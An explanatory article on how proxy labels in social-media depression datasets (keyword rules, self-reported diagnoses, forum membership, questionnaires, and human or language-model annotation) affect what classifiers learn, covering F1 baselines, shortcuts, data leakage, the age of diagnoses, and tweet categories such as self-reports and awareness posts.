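# How the Choice of Labels Shapes Depression Classifiers Built from Social Media

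## What a depression label from social media means

Depression detection from social media is a form of text classification. Researchers train a program, called a classifier, on posts or people they have marked as depressed or not depressed, and the program then sorts new ones into the same two groups. Interest in the method comes from the limits of ordinary screening. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *WPG-MoE*, cite an estimate of 332 million people with depression worldwide. He, He and Liu (2026), in *Mental Health Risk Detection From Social Media Text Data*, point out that clinical screening has difficulty reaching people who have not sought help, many of whom write about their lives online.

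Each training example has a label that marks it as showing depression (a positive) or not (a negative). Researchers who download large numbers of posts seldom have clinical assessments of the people who wrote them, so they use proxy labels, which they infer from something they can observe, such as a phrase in a post or the forum where it appeared.

### One tweet under several rules

Take an invented tweet:

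> My best friend just got diagnosed with depression and I feel so useless. How do I help her?

A simple keyword rule can label a user as depressed on the basis of a single tweet. *Methodologies for Monitoring Mental Health on Twitter* (Di Cara, Maggio and colleagues, 2023), a review of 164 papers, describes a rule that required only that a user had written "depression" in at least one tweet, with nobody checking the context. Another rule in the review required more than five uses of "depress" within two weeks, after which a clinical psychologist read the user's timeline.

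Other researchers look for a self-reported diagnosis, such as "I was diagnosed with depression". Shen and colleagues did this in 2017 for the dataset that Di Cara and colleagues found was reused most often. *Cost-sensitive Boosting Pruning Trees for depression detection on Twitter* (2019) describes how they labelled users. Positives had a tweet in which "I'm", "I was", "I am" or "I've been" preceded "diagnosed depression", and negatives had never posted the string "depress". The person who wrote the invented tweet fits neither group, because the diagnosis is someone else's and the word "depression" contains "depress". That person would have belonged in the unlabelled pool that Shen and colleagues also kept, which held users whose tweets loosely contained "depress".

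Labels assigned by hand depend on the instructions annotators follow. Suppose a tweet mentions a friend's depression diagnosis and says the writer feels useless. Karisani and Agichtein (2018), in *Did You Really Just Have a Heart Attack?*, counted a tweet as positive if it reported the illness of any particular person, so the friend's diagnosis would be enough. Kayalvizhi and Thenmozhi (2022), in *Data set creation and empirical analysis for detecting signs of depression*, had annotators mark a Reddit post as "Not depressed" if it sought help for a friend's difficulties. A language model can apply yet another rule. For *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (2026), researchers prompted Qwen3-8B to accept tweets that could plausibly express one of the writer's own depressive symptoms. The prompt lists feeling useless, so the model would probably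 accept the tweet regardless of the friend's diagnosis.

If the author had posted the same words to r/depression, a forum on Reddit, the post could have been labeled as depressed based on the forum alone. Huynh and Pham (2026), in *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, describe this convention and warn that people may be posting about others, or about a condition they do not have. A label from a questionnaire would depend on the author's score and the chosen cut-off, not the tweet. Di Cara and colleagues found studies that used cut-offs of 22 and 30 on the CES-D, a standard depression questionnaire, so someone who scores 25 would be labeled depressed in one dataset but not in the other.

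Several of these rules make sense for some purpose. A health agency that wants to count the people affected by an illness has good reason to include the friend. A service looking for authors who need help can reasonably ignore the friend's diagnosis, though it may still consider "I feel so useless" relevant.

### Four kinds of post

Much of the disagreement comes from treating unlike posts alike. Karisani and Agichtein collected 7,192 English tweets containing the names of six conditions and sorted them into four kinds:

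- A self-report is a post in which the author says that they themselves have the condition.
- A report about others gives the condition to someone else, as the invented tweet does.
- An awareness post is about the condition but mentions no particular sufferer. The prompt for Qwen3-8B includes an example, a headline-like tweet about rising depression rates among teenagers, which the model is to reject.
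- A non-health use contains the word but concerns something else, such as the Great Depression or a tropical depression.

Of the 1,213 tweets containing "depression", 37% were self-reports, 3% were reports about others, 49% were awareness posts and 11% were non-health uses. Self-reports made up no more than 4% of the tweets for any of the other conditions, which were Alzheimer's disease, heart attack, Parkinson's disease, cancer and stroke. Even so, 60% of the tweets found by searching for "depression" mentioned no sufferer. In this sample, the decision about how to label awareness posts affects many more tweets than the decision about how to label reports about others. The categories are also somewhat ambiguous. When a second annotator relabelled a tenth of the tweets, drawn from the positives, the two annotators agreed on 85%.

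### Labels on posts and labels on people

A depression label can apply to a single post (post-level) or to a person's whole posting history (user-level). Li and colleagues write the user-level task as a function F that takes a user's posts in chronological order, P = {p₁, …, pₙ}, and produces a single prediction, ŷ = F(P), of the true label y, which is 0 or 1. A post-level classifier takes only one post, pᵢ, as input.

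Problems arise when researchers move a label between the person level and the post level. Hassan (2026), in *The Divergence Hypothesis*, used a Twitter dataset in which every post by a person with a self-reported diagnosis counts as positive, and called the result a noisy proxy because a diagnosed person does not express distress in every post. In the version of the Shen dataset that Li and colleagues used, depressed users have 161 posts each on average. Labeling all of a user's posts based on one sentence about a diagnosis would therefore give the same label to about 160 other posts, whatever their topic.

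Inferring that a user is depressed from a single tweet is risky, because a tweet records a moment and depression as clinicians define it lasts at least two weeks. Di Cara and colleagues note that some papers classify individual tweets and then describe the results as if they concerned users' mental health. They had planned to record the level of labelling for every dataset in their review, but too few papers specified it.

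### Precision, recall and F1

To test a classifier, researchers compare its predictions with the labels on examples left out of training. A true positive (TP) is an example labeled positive that the classifier flags, and a false negative (FN) is one that it misses. A false positive (FP) is an example labeled negative that the classifier flags, and a true negative (TN) is one that it does not flag. "True" and "false" mean only that the prediction agrees or disagrees with the label, so if the label is a proxy for depression, these counts do not directly measure how well the classifier detects depression.

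Precision is the share of flagged cases that are right, TP / (TP + FP). Recall is the share of true cases that the classifier finds, TP / (TP + FN). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, also express directly in counts:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Suppose a test set holds 200 tweets, 100 positive and 100 negative. Three invented classifiers might do as follows.

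| Classifier | TP | FP | FN | TN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has learned something | 70 | 20 | 30 | 80 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Tosses a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Calls everything positive | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The program in the bottom row has learned nothing, yet it gets an F1 of 0.67, far above the coin's and not far below the useful classifier's. Lipton and colleagues proved that a classifier with no information about which cases are positive gets its highest expected F1 by calling all of them positive, however common or rare positives are.

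A classifier that calls every example positive gets an F1 of 2b / (1 + b), where b is the share of positives. If half the examples are positive, that is 0.67. In eRisk25, a Reddit dataset that Li and colleagues used, only 102 of 909 users are positive, so the F1 is 0.20. In a Reddit collection that Hassan assembled, 88% of the posts are positive, so it is 0.94. An F1 of 0.70 is therefore weak on a balanced test set, respectable on eRisk25, and worse than calling everything positive on Hassan's collection. Hassan reported macro-F1 instead, which averages the F1 for positives with the F1 for negatives. A classifier that never predicts a negative has an F1 of zero for negatives, which lowers its macro-F1 on that collection to 0.47.

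### Shortcuts and leakage

A classifier can beat this baseline by a wide margin and still depend on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in one dataset because of how that dataset was made but fails elsewhere. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news dataset, credits the general account of shortcuts to Geirhos and colleagues, who described decision rules that succeed on benchmark data and fail when the data shift.

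When Reddit posts are labelled by the forum they come from, the name of the condition is a likely shortcut for a classifier. Huynh and Pham checked posts from four mental-health forums and found that 69.3% of those from the anxiety forum contained "anxiety" or a close variant, and 39.8% of those from the depression forum named depression. They then deleted the names of all four conditions and ran five models again. F1 for anxiety fell by between 0.086 and 0.254. The fall was largest for a small language model trained on these labels and smallest for GPT-5.6 Luna, which had not been trained on them. Huynh and Pham suspect that training taught the small model to rely on the word, but the two models also differ in size and family, so the comparison cannot settle the cause. Such reliance would be a problem in practice because early detection is meant to find people who have not yet named their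 condition, and their posts will lack the word.

Leakage is information in the training or test data that reveals the label but would be missing in real use. Duplicated posts are a simple form of it. *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that all 3,530 distinct posts in DepSeverity, a set of Reddit posts labelled by severity of depression, also appear word for word in Dreaddit, a dataset about stress. A model trained on Dreaddit has therefore already seen every DepSeverity test post, though with a different label.

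Labelling rules can also leak into the training text. Shen and colleagues' rules ensure that every positive user has posted "depress" at least once and that no negative user ever has. Unless researchers remove the tweets containing that string, a program that searches for it will separate the two groups perfectly. Of the 119 datasets that Di Cara and colleagues examined, 80 used keywords or phrases to find positives, and the papers did not make clear whether the search terms were left in the training text.

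### How researchers assign labels in practice

In *Datasets for Depression Modeling in Social Media*, Bucur, Moldovan and colleagues (2025) searched for work on English-language data published from 2019 to 2024 and found 310 papers, 59 of which introduced new datasets. Twenty of these datasets took their labels from self-disclosure, meaning users' mentions of their own diagnosis. Annotators labelled 18 by hand, mostly post by post. The paper lists six as questionnaire-based, although one of these took its diagnoses from medical records. Three used labels assigned by software and two used keywords. The appendix lists nine more that based their labels on participation in a forum.

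This pattern exists largely because few people agree to fill in a questionnaire and hand over their posts. The datasets that label people by questionnaire are therefore small, with between 20 and 887 users, while the largest self-disclosure dataset in the appendix has 205,000.

He and colleagues reviewed 136 journal articles published from 2021 onwards and reported a more uneven mix of label sources. Of these articles, 104 (76.5%) used platform-based proxy labels, 19 used a mixture of automatic and manual labelling, seven used questionnaires, and six used clinical or administrative records.

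Bucur and colleagues count 20 self-disclosure datasets, 34% of their total. Most of the gap between that share and the 76.5% reported by He and colleagues probably comes from how each review counts, rather than from a contradiction or a rapid change. He and colleagues put keywords, hashtags, forums and users' descriptions of themselves into one category. The matching groups in the earlier review add up to 31 of 59 datasets, or 53%. He and colleagues also have no separate category for labels assigned purely by hand, which make up almost a third of the datasets in the earlier review.

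The two teams also sampled different things. Bucur and colleagues counted each new dataset once, whereas He and colleagues counted studies, so a dataset was counted again each time a study reused it. The review by He and colleagues covers suicide risk, anxiety and other conditions as well as depression, and it excludes conference papers. That is a large omission in this field, since 96 of the 164 papers in the Twitter review came from conference proceedings.

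The Twitter review, which covers 2013 to 2021 and several conditions, groups datasets differently again. Of its 119 datasets, 51 used keywords, 29 used self-disclosure, and 14 came with too little explanation to classify. Bucur and colleagues found only two keyword datasets, but these counts depend on how each review defines its categories. People also checked the keyword results in 38 of the 51 datasets, and another reviewer might well have classified some of those as manually annotated.

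Labels based on something outside the posts, such as a questionnaire or a medical record, account for 10% of the datasets in the first review, 10% of the studies in the second and 13% of the datasets in the third. Almost all the other labels are based on what people write and where they write it, or on how annotators interpret the posts.

When a classifier trained on proxy labels scores well, it may have learned to recognise depression, talk about depression, the willingness to disclose it, or the way the dataset was collected. Bucur and colleagues stress that nobody can verify a diagnosis announced online, that the mental health of people who announce none is unknown, and that those who speak openly may not resemble those who keep quiet. Li and colleagues found a sign of the last problem when they ran six detectors on 360 users labelled as depressed, whom annotators had grouped by the kind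 of evidence in their posts. The detectors were better at recognising users who disclosed their condition than users who left only a few scattered signs.

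## Collecting people who say they were diagnosed

Researchers who want to label a whole person, but have no questionnaire score or medical record, often look for a self-reported diagnosis. The procedure usually has six steps:

1. Write search patterns that combine a word for diagnosis with a name for the condition, and collect the posts that match.
2. Require a first-person subject, so that the author is the one with the diagnosis.
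3. Remove jokes, quotations and retweets.
4. Read what remains and keep only the genuine statements.
5. Work out when the diagnosis happened, if the post gives any indication.
6. Download the author's other posts and label the author as a positive.

Many researchers also delete the diagnosis post before training, so that a classifier cannot simply look for it.

### The method on Twitter in 2014

Coppersmith, Dredze and Harman (2014), in *Quantifying Mental Health Signals in Twitter*, introduced this way of collecting people on Twitter. Until then, most researchers had recruited volunteers to fill in a questionnaire and share their accounts, which kept samples small. Coppersmith and colleagues instead searched a collection of health-related tweets from 2008 to 2013 for phrases such as "I was diagnosed with X", where X was depression, bipolar disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)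 or seasonal affective disorder.

About 5,000 users had posted a tweet that matched for depression. The team read half of the matching tweets and kept 441 users, after dropping anyone with fewer than 25 tweets or too little English. They estimated that reading the other half would bring the total to 800 or 900, compared with 117 in an earlier questionnaire study. For each user, they downloaded up to 3,200 of the most recent tweets, regardless of when the diagnosis had happened. They compared these users with 5,728 randomly chosen ones.

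Their classifier combined counts of emotional words and pronouns, measures of behaviour such as tweeting after midnight, and statistical models of the words and letter sequences typical of each group. When set to wrongly flag 10% of the comparison users, it found 48% of the depression users. At 20%, it found 68%. The paper calls these figures precision, but they are recall. In a sample with the same mix of users, the 10% setting would flag about 212 depression users and 573 others, a precision of 27%. PTSD and bipolar disorder were easier to detect, with recall of 67% and 64% at the 10% setting.

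Coppersmith and colleagues acknowledged that they could not verify the diagnoses, although they thought the stigma of mental illness made false claims unlikely. They also warned that people who talk publicly about a private matter may not represent everyone with the condition.

### Filtering out false matches

A loose search pattern mostly finds the wrong posts. In *Depression alters the circadian pattern of online activity* (2020), ten Thij, Bathina and colleagues searched for tweets containing a word beginning with "diagnos" and another beginning with "depress". They found 4,002 tweets by 3,324 users. Three of the authors read every tweet and removed jokes, quotations, self-diagnoses and statements about other people, which left 1,211 users, or 36%. Because they were studying when people tweet, they also needed each user's time zone. This requirement and a language filter cut the sample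 to 688.

The share of users accepted as genuine can be even lower. For *A Collaborative Approach to Identifying Social Media Markers of Schizophrenia*, a psychiatrist and another mental health clinician assessed 671 Twitter users who had apparently disclosed schizophrenia, using the ten tweets before and after each disclosure as context. They accepted 146, rejected 424 and could not decide about 101.

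Many false matches are posts about someone else's diagnosis. Tabak and Purver (2020), in *Temporal Mental Health Dynamics on Social Media*, give the example of a tweet announcing a guinea pig's diagnosis, which their annotators removed. Chandrasekaran, Kotaki and Nagaraja (2024), in *Detecting and tracking depression through temporal topic modeling of tweets*, tried to exclude such posts automatically by requiring the word "I", "my" or "me". A tweet about a husband's diagnosis passed because it contained "my", so they removed it by hand. A stricter rule would require the exact words "I was diagnosed with". The table applies both rules to five tweets from the literature.

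| Tweet, or part of it | Contains "I", "my" or "me" | Contains "I was diagnosed with" | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My guinea pig has been diagnosed with depression" | Yes | No | Reject |
| "my husband got diagnosed for depression today" | Yes | No | Reject |
| "I was not diagnosed with depression" | Yes | No | Reject |
| "Yesterday I was diagnosed with seasonal affective disorder" | Yes | Yes | Reject |
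| "Went to my doctor today and got officially diagnosed with major depression" | Yes | No | Keep |

The pronoun rule accepts all five. The exact phrase correctly rejects the guinea pig, the husband and the denial, but it makes two mistakes. It misses the person who went to the doctor, which ten Thij and colleagues give as an example of a genuine case, and it accepts the tweet about seasonal affective disorder, which Coppersmith and colleagues rejected. That tweet opened with "The winter blues:" and ended in a link, so it was probably the start of an article. A person would easily notice this, but the tweet still matches because it has the right subject, verb and condition. Jokes cause the same problem, as when one user in the 2014 study reported a diagnosis of "seasonal ADHD" from "my bro the 'psychologist'".

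Software can help filter out text that someone else wrote, because Twitter marks retweets and Reddit has a symbol for quoted passages. Plank and Zlomuzica (2025), in *Linguistic trajectories of bipolar disorder on social media*, cleaned the histories they analysed by discarding posts with quotations or links. They also left out accounts with names containing "bot", "auto", "mod" or "admin". However, their patterns for finding people accepted "my depression" and "I have depression" as well as statements of a diagnosis, so their depression group can include people who have never seen a clinician.

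*Seeking validation in the digital age* (2025) compared self-diagnosed and professionally diagnosed users of a Reddit forum for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The self-diagnosed users were more likely to express a negative view of themselves and to seek validation from others, though the differences were small to moderate. If the two groups also write differently in depression forums, a classifier trained on both would learn from both ways of writing.

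Very strict selection rules leave few people. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible*, began with 83,140 Reddit users whose posts contained a first-person disclosure phrase and a mental health term. They required at least 20 posts per user, an explicit link between author and condition, one of eight common conditions, and at least five earlier posts, which left 1,881 people. The researchers then excluded 977 people whose disclosure named more than one of the eight conditions, and others whose wording was uncertain or who had no post that met the final criteria, leaving 739.

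Excluding people with several diagnoses makes the labels cleaner but the sample less typical. Jagfeld, Lobban and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding who uses Reddit*, profiled almost 20,000 users who reported a bipolar diagnosis and found that they often reported other psychiatric diagnoses. In Ma and colleagues' study, more than half of the people remaining at that stage had named a second condition.

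### Hand annotation on a larger scale

In *Twitter-STMHD* (2022), Suhavi, Singh and colleagues used the method to build a dataset covering eight disorders. They searched for "diagnosed with" followed by the name of a disorder or one of its synonyms, abbreviations or common misspellings, and split the results into two equal parts.

Five annotators labelled the first part, about 76,000 tweets. Two people read each tweet, and it counted as genuine only if both accepted it. About 26,000 tweets, or 34%, counted as genuine, close to the share that ten Thij and colleagues found. A clinical psychologist then checked a random sample of 500 tweets and disagreed with four of the decisions. This is good evidence that careful readers can recognise a statement of diagnosis, though the psychologist saw only tweets and could not tell whether the statements were true.

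For the second part, the team used the tweets they had accepted to write stricter patterns, which took account of negation, tweet length and the distance between the diagnosis phrase and the disorder. Their precision against the hand annotations was 94%, which may be a little optimistic because the team tested the patterns on the same tweets they had used to write them. Recall was probably much lower. The patterns accepted 17,152 tweets, and if the two parts held similar numbers of genuine statements, they found only about 62% of the genuine statements in the second part.

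Suhavi and colleagues also changed which posts they downloaded. They argued that a person who reported a diagnosis in 2016 might show no sign of depression in 2022, so the latest tweets could be the wrong ones to study. They instead collected tweets from the two years before and after the disclosure, and from the COVID-19 pandemic. They chose two years because it was the longest observation period they found in the DSM-5, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, for any of the eight disorders. After they removed people with fewer than 50 tweets or more than 5,000 followers, the depression group had 6,803 users.

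### Using language models as annotators

Some recent projects use a language model to read the posts. *MATCHA* (2026), a Chinese dataset of several disorders, instructs the model not to assume an illness unless the post explicitly mentions a confirmed diagnosis. For depression, the diagnosis must be the poster's own, but for ADHD and autism, a family member's diagnosis, such as a child's, also counts. That makes sense for finding affected families, but a classifier trained to separate ADHD from depression might learn to recognise parents rather than signs of ADHD.

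A language model can also label far too many posts as disclosures. *Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky* (2026) compared model-assisted labels for mental health disclosure with human judgements on posts from Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter. The labels had a recall of 0.977 and a precision of 0.276, so more than seven in ten of the posts labelled as disclosures were not disclosures according to the human judges. The paper concludes that scores on this benchmark mainly measure agreement with the labelling model. The result applies to one labelling system, and a stricter prompt might do better, but it is a strong reason to check a sample by hand before trusting such labels.

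### How old is the diagnosis?

Even a genuine statement can refer to a diagnosis made long ago. *RSDD-Time* (MacAvaney, Desmet and colleagues, 2018) examined this in 598 posts drawn at random from RSDD, a large Reddit dataset of people who reported a depression diagnosis. Annotators saw each diagnosis phrase with 300 characters of text on either side, and recorded when the diagnosis had happened and whether the condition still seemed to be present.

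| When the diagnosis happened | Posts |
|---|---|
| Up to 2 months before the post | 27 |
| More than 2 months and up to 1 year | 37 |
| More than 1 year and up to 3 years | 29 |
| More than 3 years | 97 |
| In the past, but no clear date | 176 |
| No indication | 232 |

Only 190 posts gave enough information to place the diagnosis in a definite period, and in 97 of these it was more than three years old. The annotators judged the condition to be current or probably current in 318 posts and past or probably past in 55. In the other 225 they could not tell. They also marked 25 posts as false matches and 16 as doubtful, such as one by someone whose diagnosis later changed from depression to ADHD.

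Annotators agreed more on the age of the diagnosis than on whether the condition was current, which a few hundred characters of text often do not show. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.64 for the first judgement and 0.41 for the second.

Diagnoses disclosed on Twitter may be more recent than those disclosed on Reddit. ten Thij and colleagues could date the diagnosis for only 93 of their 688 Twitter users, but 84% of those 93 had been diagnosed within the previous year, compared with 34% of the datable Reddit posts in RSDD-Time. Most disclosures in both studies could not be dated, and part of the gap may come from the dating rules. The Reddit annotators accepted expressions such as "at 17" or "in high school", which tend to refer to older diagnoses. The rules that ten Thij and colleagues describe convert phrases such as "2 weeks ago" into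 an interval and treat "recently" as the last three months.

Researchers can date a diagnosis by accepting only posts that say when it happened. Chandrasekaran and colleagues required a phrase such as "today" or "two days ago", which dated each diagnosis reliably but left only 229 users from two years of tweets. In the 90 days after the diagnosis, these users wrote less about physical and mental symptoms than in the 90 days before it, and more about possible causes, such as trauma or divorce. The choice of window therefore changes the data a classifier learns from, even when the users are the same.

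Automatic dating of diagnoses is improving but still makes many errors. MacAvaney and colleagues used a rule-based program to find the time expression for each diagnosis and reached an F1 of 0.53. Plank and Zlomuzica used a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to extract the expression and a similar rule-based program to convert it into a date. They got the date right in 75% of cases.

The date of the post is a poor substitute for the date of the diagnosis. If someone tweets in 2020 about a diagnosis from 2010, the window in Twitter-STMHD starts in 2018, eight years after the diagnosis. Ma and colleagues treat the post only as a reference point and do not assume it marks the diagnosis, the start of the illness or even the first disclosure. For 241 of their 739 users, they found a suitable disclosure earlier than the one they first selected.

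### What changed after five years

In *Then and Now*, Harrigian and Dredze (2022) followed the same people over time. They started with a widely used Twitter dataset from a 2015 shared task, a competition in which several teams work on the same data. It contained 477 people with a self-reported depression diagnosis, which experts had checked by hand, and 872 comparison users of similar estimated age and gender. With permission, Harrigian and Dredze matched the anonymised accounts to their originals and collected newer tweets. They recovered 444 people from the depression group but only 172 from the comparison group. They could not fully explain the imbalance, which may result from how the original data had been archived.

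The researchers divided the tweets into three periods and trained a simple word-based classifier on each. To keep the comparison fair, they used 250 random tweets per person per period and equal numbers of people from the two groups. They repeated the experiment 1,000 times, holding out different people for testing each time. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive higher than a randomly chosen negative, which is 0.50 for random guessing.

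| Trained on | Tested on 2012–2015 | Tested on 2015–2018 | Tested on 2018–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2015 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 2015–2018 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| 2018–2021 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

Classifiers trained and tested on the same period did best in 2012–2015, around the time of the disclosures. A classifier trained on those early tweets did about as well on later tweets as classifiers trained on the later ones, so newer training data brought no clear benefit, possibly because its labels were out of date. But the differences were small, and Harrigian and Dredze could not tell from this experiment alone whether the labels had become less accurate.

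So they looked at the tweets. For each person and period, they ranked tweets by how much each one raised the classifier's estimate of depression:

I(x) = Σₖ [Pₖ(depressed | all tweets) − Pₖ(depressed | all tweets except x)]

Here x is a tweet, and the sum runs over classifiers trained on different random samples of people. One author read up to 30 of the highest-ranked tweets per person and judged whether they contained evidence of depression, mainly by the DSM-5 criteria. The sample covered 300 people, some in more than one period.

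| Period | Depression group: at least some evidence | Depression group: strong evidence | Comparison group: at least some evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2015 | 164 of 215 (76%) | 136 (63%) | 15 of 83 (18%) |
| 2015–2018 | 49 of 107 (46%) | 28 (26%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| 2018–2021 | 31 of 79 (39%) | 16 (20%) | 5 of 40 (13%) |

By the last period, most people in the depression group showed no evidence of depression in these tweets. In the comparison group, three of the 83 people from the first period (4%) showed strong evidence of depression, so some of the people labeled as not depressed probably were depressed.

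The size of the decline is uncertain. Some of it may reflect the disclosures that put people in the dataset, because they made those disclosures during the first period and an explicit disclosure automatically counted as strong evidence. A lack of evidence also does not prove recovery, since a person can stay depressed and stop tweeting about it. Two other annotators reviewed part of the sample, and agreement was only fair to moderate (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was between 0.44 and 0.50). None of the three was a clinical psychologist. Still, every annotator found a decline, and a drop from 76% to 39% is hard to explain if the original labels had stayed accurate.

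The classifier's AUC fell only from 0.71 to 0.68, much less than it should have if so many people no longer showed signs of depression. Harrigian and Dredze suspected that the classifier was relying on something more stable than depression.

Several differences between the groups could help a classifier tell them apart. Irritable and confrontational tweets were common in the depression group, which may reflect neuroticism, a lasting tendency towards negative emotion. People in this group also mentioned other psychiatric conditions, and many wrote openly about sex, family conflict and drug use, subjects that most users avoid in public. Someone willing to announce a psychiatric diagnosis on Twitter is probably more willing to discuss them, so a classifier can do well by recognising oversharing. The depression group also included many fans of Harry Styles and Demi Lovato, while daily horoscopes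 were unusually common in the comparison group.

Harrigian and Dredze made three recommendations:

- **Record the date of each diagnosis and any other psychiatric conditions.** Researchers can then choose posts from the relevant period and see whether another illness might explain the language.
- **Choose comparison users by propensity matching.** This means estimating from characteristics such as age, interests and personality how likely each person is to belong to the diagnosed group, and comparing people with similar estimates.
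- **Look for accidental cues and remove them.** Their ranking of influential tweets began to reveal such cues after a few dozen examples.

The researchers did not reject self-reported diagnoses. Most people in the depression group showed clear signs of depression around the time they disclosed their diagnosis, and the researchers had studied only one dataset.

### What the label teaches a classifier

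Leaving false matches aside, a person becomes a positive by receiving a diagnosis and then disclosing it. The probability that a classifier learns to estimate therefore has two parts:

P(positive | posts) = P(diagnosed | posts) × P(discloses | diagnosed, posts)

A classifier can improve its predictions by getting better at predicting either who was diagnosed or who discloses a diagnosis. If people who overshare are more likely to disclose one, words about sex or drugs will raise the predicted probability of disclosure even if they are unrelated to depression. The model learns the language of people who were diagnosed at some point, chose to say so publicly, and may since have recovered.

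People may also disclose a diagnosis to influence how others see them. *Emotional and cognitive changes surrounding online depression identity claims* treats "I have been diagnosed with depression" as an identity claim of this kind. Samples built from such statements also leave out people who cannot get a diagnosis or are too ashamed to mention one, as *Negative affect variability differs between anxiety and depression on social media* (2024) points out.

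It is harder to say how often the disclosures are true. Rutter, Howard and colleagues (2023), in *I Haven't Been Diagnosed, but I Should Be*, noted a lack of research on the accuracy of diagnoses that people report online. *Care Trajectories of People With Mood Disorders in Quebec* (2026) offers some evidence from an ordinary health survey, comparing people's answers with the records of the province's public health insurer. Of 4,421 adults who reported a mood disorder, 36.8% had no matching diagnosis in seven years of records. Some may have been diagnosed before those records began, so this is not a rate of false claims. The opposite mismatch was more common, with 71.4% of the 9,765 people with a recorded diagnosis not reporting a mood disorder. If so many people leave a diagnosis out of a health survey, those who announce one on social media are probably a small and unusual minority.

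The method still has advantages over the alternatives. It can produce thousands of positives at little cost, far more than questionnaires do. A stated diagnosis is also better evidence of depression than use of the word "depressed" or membership in a forum. The groups the method finds resemble depressed people in other studies. Coppersmith and colleagues found more first-person pronouns and more angry and negative words in their depression group, as earlier questionnaire studies had. ten Thij and colleagues estimated that their group had about two women for every man, similar to the ratio in clinical samples.

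ten Thij and colleagues also argue that mistakes in the labels should make such findings more cautious. If some people in the depression group have recovered, and some in the comparison group are depressed, the two groups become more alike, and any difference between them is harder to detect. This is a good defence against random errors. It does not cover the oversharing that Harrigian and Dredze found, which makes the groups less alike and can make a classifier look better at detecting depression than it is.

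## Separating self-reports from posts about others, awareness posts and other uses of the word

Researchers who select people by self-reported diagnosis can discard a tweet about a husband's depression. Researchers who label single posts must decide how to label it, because a classifier running on live data will receive many like it. They must also decide how to label awareness posts and non-health uses of the word "depression", which made up most of the depression tweets that Karisani and Agichtein collected.

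Broader searches bring in even more irrelevant posts. Mowery (2017), in *Understanding Depressive Symptoms and Psychosocial Stressors on Twitter*, took 300 tweets a day from March 2013 that contained at least one of 110 keywords, including "tired", "lost" and words beginning with "depress". Annotators judged that 72% of the tweets showed no sign of depressive symptoms, including a prediction of "a new economic depression". Mowery concluded that keyword searches alone might not be suitable for monitoring public health.

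### Infection and worry in tweets about flu

Researchers tracking influenza had already met this problem. In *Separating Fact from Fear* (2013), Lamb, Paul and Dredze tried to estimate flu rates from Twitter and found that about half of their labelled flu tweets came from people who were worried about flu but did not seem to have it. They filtered out tweets unrelated to flu, then sorted the rest by whether they reported an infection or only expressed awareness, and by whether they were about the author or someone else.

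| | About the author | About someone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection | 37.2% | 15.6% | 52.8% |
| Awareness | 23.2% | 24.1% | 47.2% |

These shares come from 11,990 tweets. Paid online workers labelled them, and the researchers then checked every tweet and changed 13.5% of the labels.

"Awareness" had a wider meaning in the flu scheme than in Karisani and Agichtein's later one. It included tweets about the author, such as "I'm terrified of getting the flu." Karisani and Agichtein's awareness posts mention no particular person, so "I'm terrified of getting depression" has no obvious place among their four labels.

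Lamb and colleagues trained one classifier for each distinction, using sequences of up to three words and features they designed by hand. The hand-designed features included lists of words about infection, worry, the author and other people, and a marker for tweets that begin with a verb, such as "getting the flu!", where the missing subject is probably "I". When they removed the word sequences, F1 for telling infection from awareness fell from about 0.80 to 0.67, while F1 for telling the author from other people fell only from about 0.86 to 0.84. They suggested that the second task depends on a few words that their other features also captured.

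They then compared the volume of each kind of tweet with official weekly estimates of flu-like illness in the United States. In the 2009–10 season, when swine flu dominated the news, every method did well, with correlations of at least 0.97. The milder season of 2011–12 separated them more clearly:

| Tweets counted | Correlation with official estimates, 2011–12 |
|---|---|
| Containing flu keywords | 0.66 |
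| Related to flu | 0.72 |
| Reporting an infection | 0.80 |
| Reporting the author's own infection | 0.67 |

Lamb and colleagues' flu estimates improved when they removed awareness tweets but got worse when they removed reports about other people. They could not explain the second result. One possibility is that counting only tweets about the author's own infection discards nearly a third of the infection tweets and adds another classifier's errors. It also excludes cases of flu, such as a child's illness reported by a parent.

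### The same rule in six diseases

Karisani and Agichtein called their dataset PHM2017, after "personal health mention". They removed retweets and replies. The mix of the remaining posts varies widely between the six conditions. The last column of this table is approximate because it is calculated from their rounded percentages.

| Condition | Tweets | Self-reports | Reports about others | Awareness posts | Non-health uses | Reports about others as a share of all reports |
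|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 1,256 | 1% | 17% | 80% | 2% | 94% |
| Heart attack | 1,219 | 4% | 9% | 17% | 70% | 69% |
| Parkinson's disease | 1,040 | 2% | 9% | 65% | 24% | 82% |
| Cancer | 1,242 | 3% | 18% | 62% | 17% | 86% |
| Depression | 1,213 | 37% | 3% | 49% | 11% | 7.5% |
| Stroke | 1,222 | 3% | 11% | 29% | 57% | 79% |

The experiments used self-reports and reports about others as positives, and awareness posts and non-health uses as negatives. Reports about others make up only 7.5% of the positives in the depression tweets. Across all six conditions, the percentages imply about 605 self-reports and 811 reports about others, which makes the latter 57% of the 1,416 positives. About 449 of the self-reports come from the depression tweets. Without the depression tweets, 83% of the positives would be about someone other than the author.

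The merged label therefore means something different for each disease. Most positives for Alzheimer's disease resemble "My grandpa has Alzheimer's", so a classifier can do well by detecting mentions of relatives. First-person words are more useful for depression because most of its positives are about the author.

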